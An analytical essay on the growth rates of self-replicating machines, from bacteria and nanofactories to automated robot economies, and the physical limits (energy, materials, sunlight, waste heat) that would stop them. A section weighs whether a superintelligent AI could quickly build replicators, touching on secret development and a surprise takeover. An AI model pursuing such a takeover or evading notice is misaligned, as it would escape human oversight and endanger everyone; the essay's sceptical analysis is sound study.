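A cell can't divide until it has doubled its protein-making ribosomes, which are partly made of protein themselves. An *E. coli* ribosome contains roughly 7,500 amino acids and can join about 20 per second, so it needs about six minutes to make the protein for another ribosome, even if it does nothing else. A model by Kostinski and Reuveni, described in the magazine Physics (2020), ties the speed limit on cell growth to this self-copying. According to the same article, researchers still don't fully understand what limits growth after more than 60 years of work.

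The six-minute limit applies to only one kind of machine. Asimov Press's *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* suggests that simpler ribosomes and smaller genomes might let cells divide faster, and a replicator without ribosomes would have some other bottleneck. But the same reasoning applies to every replicator, because each contains a part that makes the other parts and can't double faster than that part can make a copy of itself. In Freitas's design, that part is the pair of arms.

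A limit that applied to all replicators would have to come from physics. England, a physicist at MIT, proposed a result that many readers have taken for such a limit. He starts from the idea that a process which practically never runs backwards must give off heat. Bacteria regularly divide, for example, but two bacteria essentially never turn back into one bacterium and the food it consumed. The less likely the reverse process is, the more heat the forward process must release.

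England estimated how improbable the reverse of replication is from the time a protein bond takes to break by itself, about 600 years. He calculated that an *E. coli* cell dividing every 20 minutes must release at least about 75 kT of heat for each of its 1.6 billion protein bonds, plus at most 10 kT per bond for the ordering of its molecules. (One kT is the typical energy of random molecular motion.) The real bacterium releases 220 kT per bond, less than three times the minimum. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow?*, which covers the version England later published, puts the heat at no more than about six times the minimum. Both figures seem to place bacteria close to the fastest replication that physics permits.

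They aren't, because the minimum heat hardly depends on the division time. It contains the term

2 × ln(number of bonds × bond lifetime ÷ division time)

and a logarithm changes very slowly. Dividing in one second instead of 20 minutes would raise the minimum from about 75 units per bond to about 90. Taken literally, the 220 units that *E. coli* already spends would permit a division time shorter by a factor of about 10²⁹. England's formula is therefore a minimum for heat, and for practical purposes it sets no minimum time.

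The formula may also be a poor guide to heat. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that the usual interpretation confuses two kinds of decay. The formula concerns a replicator that turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from. Real replicators die and fall apart into waste, a separate process whose rate no general law connects to the speed of growth. When Kolchinsky puts the actual death rate of *E. coli* into the formula, the minimum heat is about 50 billion times smaller than the heat the cell gives off, and smaller than the energy from a single molecule of the cell's fuel.

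England gives an example in which durability affects speed. An RNA replicator needs at least 7 kilocalories per mole to double every hour and has about 10 available. DNA lasts millions of times longer, so the same reaction with DNA would need 16 and couldn't run that fast. If that is right, more durable replicators need more energy to copy themselves at the same speed. Kolchinsky objects that the RNA can also revert by a different reaction, which under some conditions takes a minute per unit instead of the four years England assumed, so even the minimum in this example is uncertain.

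Nobody has derived a useful universal minimum for the doubling time from these arguments. The practical limits are still how fast the parts can move and how much power a kilogram of machinery can take in and give off as heat.

### Robots and factories

Forethought's 2025 note deals with much larger machines. It estimates that the stock of robots and other equipment would double in about a year, given present physical technology and cheap, abundant AI to direct the robots.

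It reaches that figure in two ways. The one Forethought trusts more compares what factories produce with what they are worth. A factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion of new equipment in a year could double itself in a year. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of about two years. (The note prints billions instead of trillions, evidently by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) The calculation ignores the cost of human labour, but Forethought thinks running factories around the clock would more than make up for this. Better direction by AI might then shorten the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

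The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn what it cost to make. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive would earn $240,000, so if it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost assumes the robots are made in rented space in existing factories. If the number of robots doubled every few months, new factories would be needed just as often, and a factory that its owners expected to pay off over ten years would have to be paid off in one. Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years for this reason, then halves it because AI would replace the paid engineers and managers.

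Forethought says it is less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions. The main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, while the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

The energy formula gives a similar answer. A reader of Forethought's note estimated that industrial equipment takes about 100 MJ per kilogram to make and handles 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, which gives a doubling time between four months and three years. Drexler's figure for the energy needed to make molecular products is also 100 MJ per kilogram, so in this formula only the power changes the doubling time. About three watts per kilogram gives a year, and a million watts per kilogram gives 100 seconds.

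Forethought suggests that doubling times would eventually reach a limit of days or weeks, after a long period of improvement. It used animals with brains, the fruit fly and the rat, as models because bacteria seemed too simple to compare with machines that have to rebuild an economy. It also extended the learning curves of existing industries to the point where the Earth could power no more robots. Depending on the curve, doubling times fell to a few days, a few hours, or less than a second. It is absurd for a factory to copy itself in under a second, so curves fitted to ordinary industries must become unreliable somewhere before that point.

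Several readers objected in the comments, and some of the objections have force:

- One asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible replicator, since nobody thinks a cheetah sets the top speed of a vehicle. One of the note's authors agreed that it had been wrong to call days or weeks an upper bound. Machines might beat the fly, or the fly might be incapable of the work.
- The same author pointed out that the estimate assumes owners reinvest everything. Today they reinvest about 20% of output, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long.
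- Another reader noted that a solar panel takes one to four years to collect the energy needed to make another panel, so a solar-powered factory built with present technology couldn't double in much less than a year. Others replied that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, doubles in a day or two. That answers a claim about what physics allows, but it does nothing for a factory with today's panels.
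- A new mine takes more than a decade from exploration to approval and over four years after that to plan and build. An author replied that slow construction needn't slow the doubling, because a growing industry could start eight mines for every one it has now. It would have to start them years before it needed them, when it had only an eighth as many robots.

The more recent estimates put one doubling at about a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on US industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July 2026 interview by Fin Moorhouse, Binder bases this on input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. He uses them to trace the steel, power and machine tools that go into making more of the same, treating labour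 as free. He thinks the result holds under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

This is a more careful version of Forethought's comparison of output with capital, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Forethought credits Binder as one of the two people who suggested that method. A commenter who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because statistics on existing industry can show what present equipment could do if its owners wanted nothing but more equipment, but not what owners will want or anything about molecular machines. The case for much faster growth, such as the weekly doublings that Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, depends on technology that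 doesn't exist yet.

### Whether bacteria are a fair guide

Freitas and Forethought draw opposite conclusions from simplicity. Freitas argued that a replicator needn't make anything except itself, so its designer could strip it down for speed. That is reasonable for a free-living replicator whose only purpose is to multiply, and a bacterium is the closest living comparison. But no known species of bacteria eats everything, and the ones that divide in 20 minutes do so on food that suits them.

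Forethought's machines have to make robots, mines and power stations, and a nanofactory that could only make more nanofactories would be of little use to its owner. Versatility lengthens the doubling time in two ways. First, the machine needs equipment that copying alone wouldn't require, which must also be copied. Second, making other products slows copying, so a machine that devotes half of its output to them takes twice as long to double. The same trade-off exists in cells, where ribosomes that are making other proteins can't help make new ribosomes.

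An owner can put off the time spent building the product by having the machines copy themselves first, but the extra equipment slows copying from the start. In Phoenix's design, most of the extra mass is spare fabricators, computers and structure, and even this factory, which has fairly little extra equipment, takes three or four times as long to copy itself as its fabricators do. A rat is a less favorable comparison because it uses much of its food to keep warm and move about, which a factory wouldn't do.

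A bacterium's doubling time of 10 to 20 minutes is good evidence of how fast a very small, single-purpose, well-fed replicator can copy itself, but poor evidence about anything that has to build weapons or power stations. Applying the figure to such a machine needs separate justification. The choice of doubling time matters because growing from a kilogram to a thousand tonnes takes about 20 doublings, which is under seven hours at the pace of *E. coli*, eight or nine days at the pace Phoenix calculated for his nanofactory, and 20 years for factories that double once a year.

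## Where the first working stock would come from

All these growth times start from the moment a complete replicator works. The time somebody needs to design, build and debug the first one comes on top:

total time = time to the first working stock + T × log₂(M/M₀)

For fast replicators, building the first machine would probably take much longer than the growth that follows. In an undated interview with the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with technological catastrophes, Freitas estimated that a well-focused programme would need 16 years and about $900 million to produce a simple desktop nanofactory. He added that it could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much. If replicators double every 1,000 seconds, one machine grows to the mass of a converted biosphere in 30 hours, and 16 years is about 4,700 times as long. Cutting the doubling time to 100 seconds would shorten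 the growth by 27 hours.

More preparation might be needed even after a single assembler works. In an interview, Freitas was very sceptical of Phoenix's suggestion that people could scale up from self-copying assemblers to a full nanofactory in months or even weeks. A factory has to coordinate trillions of units, route feedstock and waste through them, test the parts and work around failed production lines. A lone assembler does none of this, so engineers would have to design, test and rework these systems separately. Freitas had also found that many reactions that looked plausible on paper failed when he examined them closely.

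Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2008 essay. He thought Drexler's *Nanosystems* used suitably cautious assumptions except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. Real faults are often harder to find. Yudkowsky gave the difficulty of design and debugging as his main reason for believing nanotechnology might arrive gradually.

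### Machines that make most of themselves

The same essay points out that self-replication is a matter of degree. A system might make 25%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one expensive computer chip made elsewhere. There may be no specific date when self-replication arrives, which also matters for races between rival groups.

A system with 99% closure grows as fast as one with 100% at first, but falls far behind once it needs outside parts faster than they can be supplied. Suppose a tonne of machinery can build another tonne in a day, but 1% of every copy consists of chips from an outside supplier, who can deliver one tonne of chips a day. After a week the stock weighs 128 tonnes, and the next doubling would take 1.28 tonnes of chips. From then on, the chip supply limits growth to 100 tonnes of new machinery a day, however much machinery sits idle. The stock would take 27 years to reach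 a million tonnes, compared with 20 days at full closure.

If the supplier doubled its output every two years, the stock would reach a million tonnes in just under seven years. The stock's doubling time would settle at about two years, because in the long run the stock can grow only as fast as the supply of the part it can't make.

A stockpile postpones the problem. Somebody who bought 10,000 tonnes of chips in advance could reach a million tonnes in the original 20 days, though it would be hard to buy that many without attracting attention. Better closure also postpones the problem, but not by much. Reducing the imported share from 1% to 0.1% lets the same stockpile support ten times the mass, which is only 3.3 more doublings.

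Percentages by weight can also make a system look nearer to full closure than it is, because the parts that are hardest to make are often light. Freitas and Merkle describe a volunteer project to design a lunar factory. Its technical leader hoped to reach 99% closure by weight with existing robotics and then "begin the battle" over the last 1%. Closing that last 1% could easily take longer than all the earlier work.

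A system might make all its own components and still depend on outside power or instructions. In the Lifeboat Foundation interview, Freitas recommended using this dependence as a safety measure. Replicators would need broadcast instructions and a supplied ingredient, so they could copy themselves only in a controlled, artificial setting. A builder who wanted a dangerous replicator would leave these safeguards out, but would then have to achieve full closure.

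### A hundred tonnes on the Moon

The lunar factory described earlier, with its 100-tonne seed and one-year replication time, shows what full closure involves for ordinary machinery. Both figures appear in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of the summer study that designed the factory. But the replication time is one working year, which the report's growth table counts as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon spends half its time in the dark.

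The factory also couldn't start copying itself as soon as it landed. Robots would first spend a working year levelling the ground, melting lunar soil into a floor and unpacking the machinery, until the seed covered a disc 120 metres across. Growing a thousandfold would therefore take 11 working years, or 22 calendar years.

The designers first assumed the mass and the replication time, then estimated that making 100 tonnes of components in a working year would require between 63 and 146 tonnes of machinery. This implies a replication time of roughly 8 to 18 working months, which is consistent with their assumption, but they called the numbers "only crude estimates".

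They also wrote that the factory's output could reach about a million tonnes a year in ten years. Their table gives only 51,200 tonnes if each factory builds its own copy. The larger figure requires all existing factories to work together on each new one, so that it can start helping sooner. This is close to the continuous replication described earlier, and the ten years are again working years.

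With conventional machinery, a seed can't shrink much below this size, because a complete replicator needs equipment for every function and each piece has a minimum size. The design includes two chemical plants of 1,250 kilograms each, and the smallest practical plant of that type weighs about 1,000 kilograms. The chip factory weighs another 7 tonnes, according to Freitas and Merkle. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes landing only 10 tonnes, but that seed has to grow to 100 tonnes before it copies itself, which adds more than three doublings at the start.

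Earlier studies of space manufacturing had proposed 90% to 96% closure, with the remaining "vitamin parts" sent from Earth. The NASA team aimed for 100% and calculated how much more lunar soil the last few percent would require. Reaching 90% takes between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. Reaching 100% takes 45 kilograms if the factory uses only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 if it uses the 84 elements common in American industry. To copy itself, a 100-tonne factory would have to process 4,500 tonnes of soil with 18 elements, or about 300,000 tonnes with 84. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the report, estimates that using all 84 would lengthen the replication time to between 100 and 1,000 years. The designers therefore had to do without most of the rare elements.

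Each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, and some of those may need further machines, so the list of parts can keep growing. If each part on the list requires half a new part on average, the list ends up twice its original length. At 0.9 new parts it ends up ten times as long, and at one or more it never stops growing. The NASA team saw no reason in principle why a real factory couldn't make all its own parts, since human industry as a whole does, but wrote that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

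### How a small stock can die out

Molecular machinery might avoid these minimum sizes, which is why Freitas could start his calculation from a single microscopic machine. However, that one machine may break before it has made a copy.

Suppose each machine makes copies at an average rate b and fails permanently at an average rate d, with b greater than d. Let q be the chance that one machine and all its descendants eventually die out. The first thing that happens to the machine is either a failure, with probability d/(b + d), or a completed copy, with probability b/(b + d). After a copy there are two machines, and both family lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

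q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

When b is greater than d, the solution is q = d/b. If n machines start independently, the chance that all their lines die out is (d/b)ⁿ.

| Failures for every 100 copies made | One starter | 10 starters | 100 starters | 1,000 starters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 0.1% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 90 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |

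At a given failure rate, the starting stock's chance of survival depends on the number of machines, not their mass. A hundred of Freitas's replicators together weigh less than one bacterium, but even with 90 failures for every 100 copies, the population is almost certain to survive. The 100-tonne lunar seed is a single starter, and its designers gave it repair robots partly to keep the failure rate low.

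Failures also slow the growth of a stock that survives. The growth rate is the copying rate minus the failure rate, so with 90 failures for every 100 copies, each doubling takes ten times as long as it would without failures. Growth that would have taken 30 hours takes 12.5 days. If machines fail at least as fast as they copy themselves, the stock dies out, however large it was at the start.

The formula assumes that machines fail independently, but a design fault or a batch of impure feedstock could destroy a thousand machines as easily as one. But a builder who still has the equipment that made the first replicator can make another, so extinction is a serious setback only when each starter is expensive. The danger of extinction also passes quickly if the machines are reliable, since one machine becomes a hundred in fewer than seven doublings, though early machines probably won't be reliable.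 Freitas told the Lifeboat Foundation that he expected the first nanofactories to be primitive and fairly unreliable, to need a lot of supervision and maintenance, and to improve slowly over one or two decades.

### What laboratories can build

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, ran the carbon-placing experiments mentioned earlier. Its researchers use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp needle over a surface and maps the atoms by measuring a tiny current across the gap. Experimenters often don't know how the atoms at the needle's tip are arranged, which makes controlled chemistry with the tip difficult.

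In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual microscope arrangement. They scattered tall, stiff molecules over a silicon surface and gave the probe above it a flat end. Each molecule acts as a needle that images the probe and can also react with it at a chosen spot. In 27 of 28 trials, the team removed one selected hydrogen atom just by bringing a molecule and the probe together and separating them again at zero voltage.

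In May 2026, Cowie and colleagues reported using the same method to add material. Each of their molecules carries a pair of carbon atoms, which it leaves behind on the probe. They tested the four steps needed to build two chains of four carbon atoms side by side:

| Step | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Place a first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
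| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

These yields are high for chemistry on single molecules. Bonding carbon to carbon already in place is also an advance, because building a solid object requires adding to what is there. But errors accumulate with each step. If the four steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of building even this eight-atom structure without a mistake is 70%.

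Freitas's minimal replicator has about 70 million atoms. Even if the atoms could all be added in carbon pairs, building it would take 35 million placements. An even chance of making no mistake would require an error rate of about one in 50 million, while Cowie and colleagues missed their target about once in 15 attempts. A practical machine could tolerate some errors or repair them, as cells do, but it would still have to miss far less often than once in 15 attempts.

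Speed is a bigger obstacle. The paper's main text gives no building rate, but the procedure is clearly slow. For every placement, the experimenters move the probe over a fresh molecule, remove its protective cap, and bring the two surfaces together in tiny steps, taking an image after each. At one placement a minute, which is probably generous, 35 million placements would take 67 years. Freitas's calculation assumes a robot arm that makes a million placements a second.

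This system's closure is practically zero. Chemists make the molecular tools in bulk by ordinary methods, and each tool delivers its pair of carbon atoms only once. The microscope, the vacuum chamber and the equipment that cools everything to −269°C come from outside, and nothing the team has built could replace any part of them.

*Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of work by the company's researchers, reports that they have also removed selected silicon atoms. Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (2026) reports that an international team has used electron beams to move columns of atoms inside a solid. Unlike the microscope, the beams can control atoms below the surface, but they rearrange atoms already in the crystal and don't build anything from feedstock.

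Progress by these routes has been slow. Damian Allis, a chemist who worked on the carbon experiments, had spent more than 22 years on the theory before he could report the results, according to Future Timeline. Freitas's 16-year plan scheduled the first controlled placement of carbon on diamond for the end of the fifth year. Cowie and colleagues have done something similar on silicon, which is easier to work with. If that counts as reaching the end of the fifth year, the plan has 11 years left, or 22 if the remaining work takes twice as long as planned.

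### Whether a superintelligent AI could do it quickly

These forecasts assume that humans do the research. Yudkowsky has argued for many years that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at every relevant kind of thinking, could get a first replicator much sooner. In his outline, the AI would work out a design by calculation, have ordinary laboratories make crude machinery from the kinds of molecules that living cells use, and then use that machinery to build better machinery. Slow progress with microscopes is therefore weak evidence against his argument, since the AI wouldn't start with microscopes.

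The most detailed reply came in 2023 from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal and who examined past attempts to build a nanofactory. Freitas and Merkle's collaborators had produced careful simulations of tools for building diamond, but only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined them. After ten months that team had only a few poor images of a diamond surface, and it switched to silicon.

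titotal also found that the simulations disagreed. In one set, a tool failed to leave its carbon pair behind in four runs out of five, while a later and more advanced simulation had it succeed every time. Nobody can solve the underlying quantum equations exactly for systems of this size, so every simulation uses approximations, and somebody has to do the experiment to learn which approximation was right. An AI could speed up parts of the work, titotal argued, but it would still have to wait for samples, deliveries and repairs. It could avoid the wait by building a fully automated laboratory, but that is a large project in itself, and the AI would have to complete it without the help of nanotechnology.

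Some of titotal's evidence is now out of date. In 2023, titotal wrote that placing a single carbon pair had proved too hard, and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. Cowie and colleagues have since placed hundreds of pairs, though on silicon. The argument about experiments still holds, because Cowie and colleagues succeeded through years of laboratory work. It would be weaker if someone had gone straight from a simulation to a working device.

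In a separate online debate, another critic argued that the information an AI would need doesn't exist yet. Physicists had to build particle accelerators to learn how matter behaves at high energies, because they couldn't have worked it out from other measurements. Similarly, someone designing a new kind of molecular machine needs measurements of the particular molecules involved. AI systems that predict protein shapes don't remove this need, because knowing a protein's shape is only part of knowing what it does.

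The defender of fast development in that debate replied that an AI needn't predict everything, because it needs only one working design out of an enormous number and can choose molecules whose behaviour is easy to calculate. Engineers can't predict the swirls of water in a pipe either, but they can build a pipe that delivers water. The critic answered that engineers found such dependable designs by experimenting. That is a fair account of the history, but it doesn't show that a much better reasoner would need as many experiments as people did. The defender was also unsure, and wouldn't have bet at even odds for or against an AI succeeding without experiments.

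The two sides disagree less than they seem to. titotal thought it more than 95% likely that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible, if the designer may use any material. A commenter who disagreed with titotal about AI accepted that the problem is extremely hard and that people won't solve it soon. They disagreed about how long a million cooperating superintelligences would take. The commenter guessed that the superintelligences would have about an even chance of building something like a powerful nanofactory, and thought they could set up an automated laboratory in a year or two if a whole country did as they asked. titotal expected the laboratory alone to take longer, and doubted that so many people would keep the secret. The commenter replied that the work needn't be secret.

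That reply makes fast development more believable but weakens the case for a surprise takeover, because an AI that already controls a country might do as well with ordinary robots.

Much of the disagreement is about how many rounds of experiments must run one after another. An AI can run a thousand tests side by side, but it can't start a test whose design depends on a result it doesn't have yet. If each round takes a week, 20 rounds take less than five months and 500 take nearly ten years. Faster thinking shortens the gaps between rounds, and better thinking may reduce the number of rounds, but neither makes a sample grow or a reaction finish sooner. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many rounds are needed. At a week per round, an AI could go from a design to a working replicator within a fortnight only if two rounds were enough.

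## Finding where exponential growth stops

A working replicator multiplies exponentially only while each copy can replicate as the first one did. Freitas and Merkle give four conditions for this. Replicators need plenty of material, energy and instructions. They must remove waste and finished products that would otherwise get in their way. They need room to place or move new copies. And they must not die or be destroyed faster than they multiply.

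When one of these conditions fails, growth usually becomes slower than exponential before it stops. In linear growth, the stock gains the same mass every hour. In quadratic growth, its mass rises with the square of the elapsed time, so doubling the time quadruples the mass. Both are polynomial growth, in which mass rises with a fixed power of time. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any polynomial growth.

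Growth becomes linear when replicators depend on something that arrives at a fixed rate, such as sunlight. Suppose a stock with replication time τ is already using the whole supply when it reaches a mass M₁. From then on it can add only M₁ in each replication time, however large it gets, so

time from M₁ to M = τ × (M/M₁ − 1)

If growth had stayed exponential, with every part starting work at once, the same increase would have taken τ × ln(M/M₁). A thousandfold increase takes 999 replication times if growth is linear and about seven if it is exponential. A limit that takes effect ten doublings before the target can therefore account for most of the total time.

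### Running out of material

A scarce element slows replicators down and also limits their total mass. Growth stays exponential despite the slowdown, because each copy only has to sift more material. A shortage of sulphur could make replication up to 41 times slower, which would stretch Freitas's worst-case replication time from two hours to about three and a half days. He also gave maximum slowdowns of 26 times for fluorine, 19 for nitrogen and 13 for phosphorus, though he thought careful design could avoid most of these.

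A shortage of sulphur would stop growth only two or three doublings before a shortage of carbon would. Living things contain about 10¹³ kilograms of sulphur, enough for roughly 1.2 to 2.7 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of machines that are 4% to 8% sulphur. That is between a tenth and a quarter of the mass that the biosphere's carbon would allow. Replicators that also mined sulphur from the ground could make up some of the difference.

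The number of possible doublings also depends on the source of carbon. Road asphalt, at about 3 × 10¹³ kilograms worldwide, would support five fewer doublings than the biosphere. Methane under the sea floor contains 10 to 20 times as much carbon as living things, which would allow three or four more doublings than the biosphere. Carbonate rock contains about 9,000 times as much, enough for 13 more, but it has almost no usable energy. Methane is also a poor fuel where there is no oxygen. Freitas calculates that combining it with carbon dioxide yields only 0.5 MJ per kilogram of carbon, while building a kilogram of replicator might take 100 MJ.

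For factories, material limits depend heavily on the design. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that enough solar power for a hundredfold increase in world energy use would require 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times all known and suspected deposits. They add that ordinary rock contains thousands of times as much, which better mining might be able to extract. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, a 2026 post about how fast an automated economy could expand its energy supply, uses a design that needs about a sixth as much copper per megawatt, so the known and suspected deposits would be enough. Other elements would run short sooner. The post's design would exhaust present reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, five times the world's current energy use, and reserves of tin at about 1,000 terawatts. The oceans could supply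 more iodine, and a different solar cell might need no caesium.

### The logistic curve

Biologists often describe a population that is using up its resources with the logistic equation:

growth per hour = R × M × (1 − M/K)

Here M is the current mass, K is the largest mass the environment can support, and R is the growth rate when resources are plentiful (0.693 divided by the doubling time). When M is 1% of K, the last factor is 0.99 and growth is almost exponential. The growth rate per unit of mass falls to half of R when M reaches half of K, and to a tenth of R at 90% of K. Over time, M follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at K.

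This curve offers little protection, because scarcity doesn't slow the replicators much until they have consumed most of the carbon. A logistic stock reaches half of K at almost exactly the time when unchecked exponential growth would have reached K, and it reaches 99% of K 6.6 doubling times later. With a doubling time of 1,000 seconds, replicators that started from one of Freitas's machines would consume half the available carbon in 30 hours and 99% of it in 32.

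A few weeks of early measurements would also give almost no information about the ceiling, because two stocks whose ceilings differ a thousandfold grow almost identically until they approach the lower one.

The equation treats K as fixed, but living things grow back. Freitas estimates that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to outpace its recovery. Very slow replicators might therefore never consume all of it.

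### Sunlight

A square metre of ground receives roughly 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night. Machines that captured 30% of it would have 60 watts. If building a kilogram takes 100 MJ, a layer weighing one kilogram per square metre would take about 19 days to double its mass at that power.

Once machines cover the ground, a thicker layer catches no more light, so each additional kilogram takes about 19 days. Going from one kilogram to two takes 19 days, from two to four takes 39, and from four to eight takes 77. Growth can stay exponential only if the machines spread onto bare ground.

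Fast machines reach this limit while the layer they form is still very thin. With a replication time of 1,000 seconds, 60 watts per square metre can support the full rate for only 0.6 grams of machines per square metre, or about 9 × 10¹⁰ kilograms over all the world's land. Machines that take a day to build their own mass could keep multiplying exponentially until the layer weighed about 50 grams per square metre.

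Freitas did a similar calculation for replicators that build themselves from rock and live on sunlight. He assumed they captured 30% of strong sunlight for eight hours a day, an average of 40 watts per square metre. Even if they already covered all the land, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of living things. By then they would have turned roughly the top centimetre of the ground into machinery.

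A population of airborne replicators stops growing exponentially when the machines begin to shade one another. While they are few, each gets full sunlight, and every copy adds to the energy the population collects. Once their combined cross-sections equal the Earth's surface area, a new machine mostly takes light from those below it. Replicators with a radius of 275 nanometres reach this point at a total mass of 3.7 × 10¹¹ kilograms, when they have used less than a thousandth of the carbon in the air.

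Freitas gives these replicators a copying time of 2,750 seconds, so a population starting from one machine reaches the shading limit in two days. Growth then becomes linear, and he calculates that using up the remaining carbon in the air would take 72 days, compared with six hours if growth stayed exponential.

Even 72 days is probably too short. Building at that rate would need about 8% of all the sunlight reaching the Earth, but the machines he describes can use 5% at most. At 5%, the job would take about 110 days. Smaller machines wouldn't speed it up, because the available sunlight sets the linear rate. They would copy themselves faster but begin to shade one another at a smaller total mass.

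Nanofactories and ordinary robot factories have the same energy supply. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the sunlight striking the planet at about 8,600 times the world's present energy demand. That leaves room for 13 doublings of energy use, which would take 13 years if each took a year. Forethought similarly thinks world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and expects energy to run short before materials do.

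In practice there may be fewer doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would raise energy use a hundredfold. Doing this on the oceans would require an average of more than 250 watts per square metre, which is more than the average square metre receives. If the panels produced 60 watts per square metre, they would have to cover about 9% of the oceans. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that its solar design could deliver about 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the land on Earth. That is a little over eight doublings from today's energy use.

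But energy need not keep growth slow before space runs out. The same post calculates how soon a stripped-down solar grid, including its factories, could produce enough energy to build another. The grid leaves out the durability that makes today's panels heavy, and each part is designed to last one year. The shortest doubling time it finds is between about ten days and a month. The calculation covers only the energy supply. According to the post, robots and computer chips might limit growth more because their supply chains are longer.

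### Waste heat

Sunlight doesn't limit replicators that feed on biomass, because the biomass supplies both material and energy. Freitas found that heat would limit them instead. All the energy they use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space.

A warm surface radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. For a planet with the Earth's surface area, Freitas gets about 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ watts, with T in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). At a steady temperature, this has to equal the heat from sunlight plus the heat from the replicators:

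heat from replicators = 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts

At 300 K (27°C), Earth radiates 2.27 × 10¹⁷ watts. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of that, so the replicators can release about 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts without raising the temperature above 300 K.

Replicators that copy themselves in 100 seconds, using 100 MJ per kilogram, need a million watts per kilogram. They reach this limit at about 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 50 million tonnes. From then on they can build only about half a million tonnes per second, and growth is linear.

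Freitas calculates that about 17 doublings remain at this point and that they take around seven months. Both figures are too high on his own assumptions. His energy figure for the last doubling is 5 × 10²³ joules, or 100 MJ for every kilogram of biomass on Earth. But he also assumes that only the carbon, 23% of the biomass, becomes replicators, and the last doubling builds only half of those. At 100 MJ per kilogram, building that half releases 6 × 10²² joules. His figure is also five times the energy he estimates would be released by burning the whole biosphere.

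With the smaller total, between 14 and 15 doublings remain when the heat limit takes effect. They take 27 days instead of seven months, with about 13 days for the last doubling and another 13 for all the earlier linear growth. If growth stayed exponential, they would take about 17 minutes.

Freitas's best-known figure is twenty months, for replicators that warm the Earth by only 4°C. The same correction reduces it to about four and a half months.

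Freitas's climate model introduces an error in the other direction. It leaves out reflected sunlight and the greenhouse effect, and puts the Earth's average temperature before any replicators exist at 8°C, when the real average is about 15°C. He suggested that a more realistic value for how well the surface radiates heat would lengthen the last doubling by about 40%. But with that value, his equation puts the planet above 300 K (about 27°C) from sunlight alone.

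*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses a simple model that includes both missing effects. Balbi and Lingam used it to estimate how long a civilisation could keep increasing its energy use before its planet became uninhabitable, but the formula works equally well for replicators. The table gives each model's estimate of how long linear growth takes to produce 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators at 100 MJ per kilogram.

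| Temperature the replicators stay below | Freitas's climate model | Balbi and Lingam's model |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C above the model's starting point | 140 days | 202 days |
| 300 K (27°C) | 27 days | 65 days |
| 373 K (100°C) | 4 days | 6 days |

The answer depends far more on the temperature chosen than on the model. Only the last row is close to a physical limit, because water boils above 100°C and replicators that depend on chemistry in water can then no longer feed. They don't have to stop at 300 K, so the heat limit gives a timescale of months if they slow down to avoid notice and less than a week otherwise.

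Local heat could slow the replicators before the whole planet warmed. The oceans could absorb all the heat from consuming the biosphere and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree, but most of the food is on land, surrounded by air, which conducts heat badly. Freitas estimates the temperature difference across a centimetre of still air around the vegetation. By his formula, replicators that consumed the biosphere in 27 days would be about 30°C hotter than the air beyond that layer, and in four days, about 200°C hotter. These figures are too high because hot air rises and carries heat away, but replicators working at the four-day pace would probably still cook or burn much of their food.

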